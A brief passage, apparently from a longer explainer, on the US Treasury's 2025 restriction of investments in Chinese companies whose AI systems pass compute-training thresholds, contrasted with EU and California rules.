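One American rule uses the EU's figure for a different purpose. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has prohibited certain investments in Chinese companies involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences. If a Chinese company had trained the example generator, some American investors might have been barred from funding the company, although California would not have required a safety report from it.
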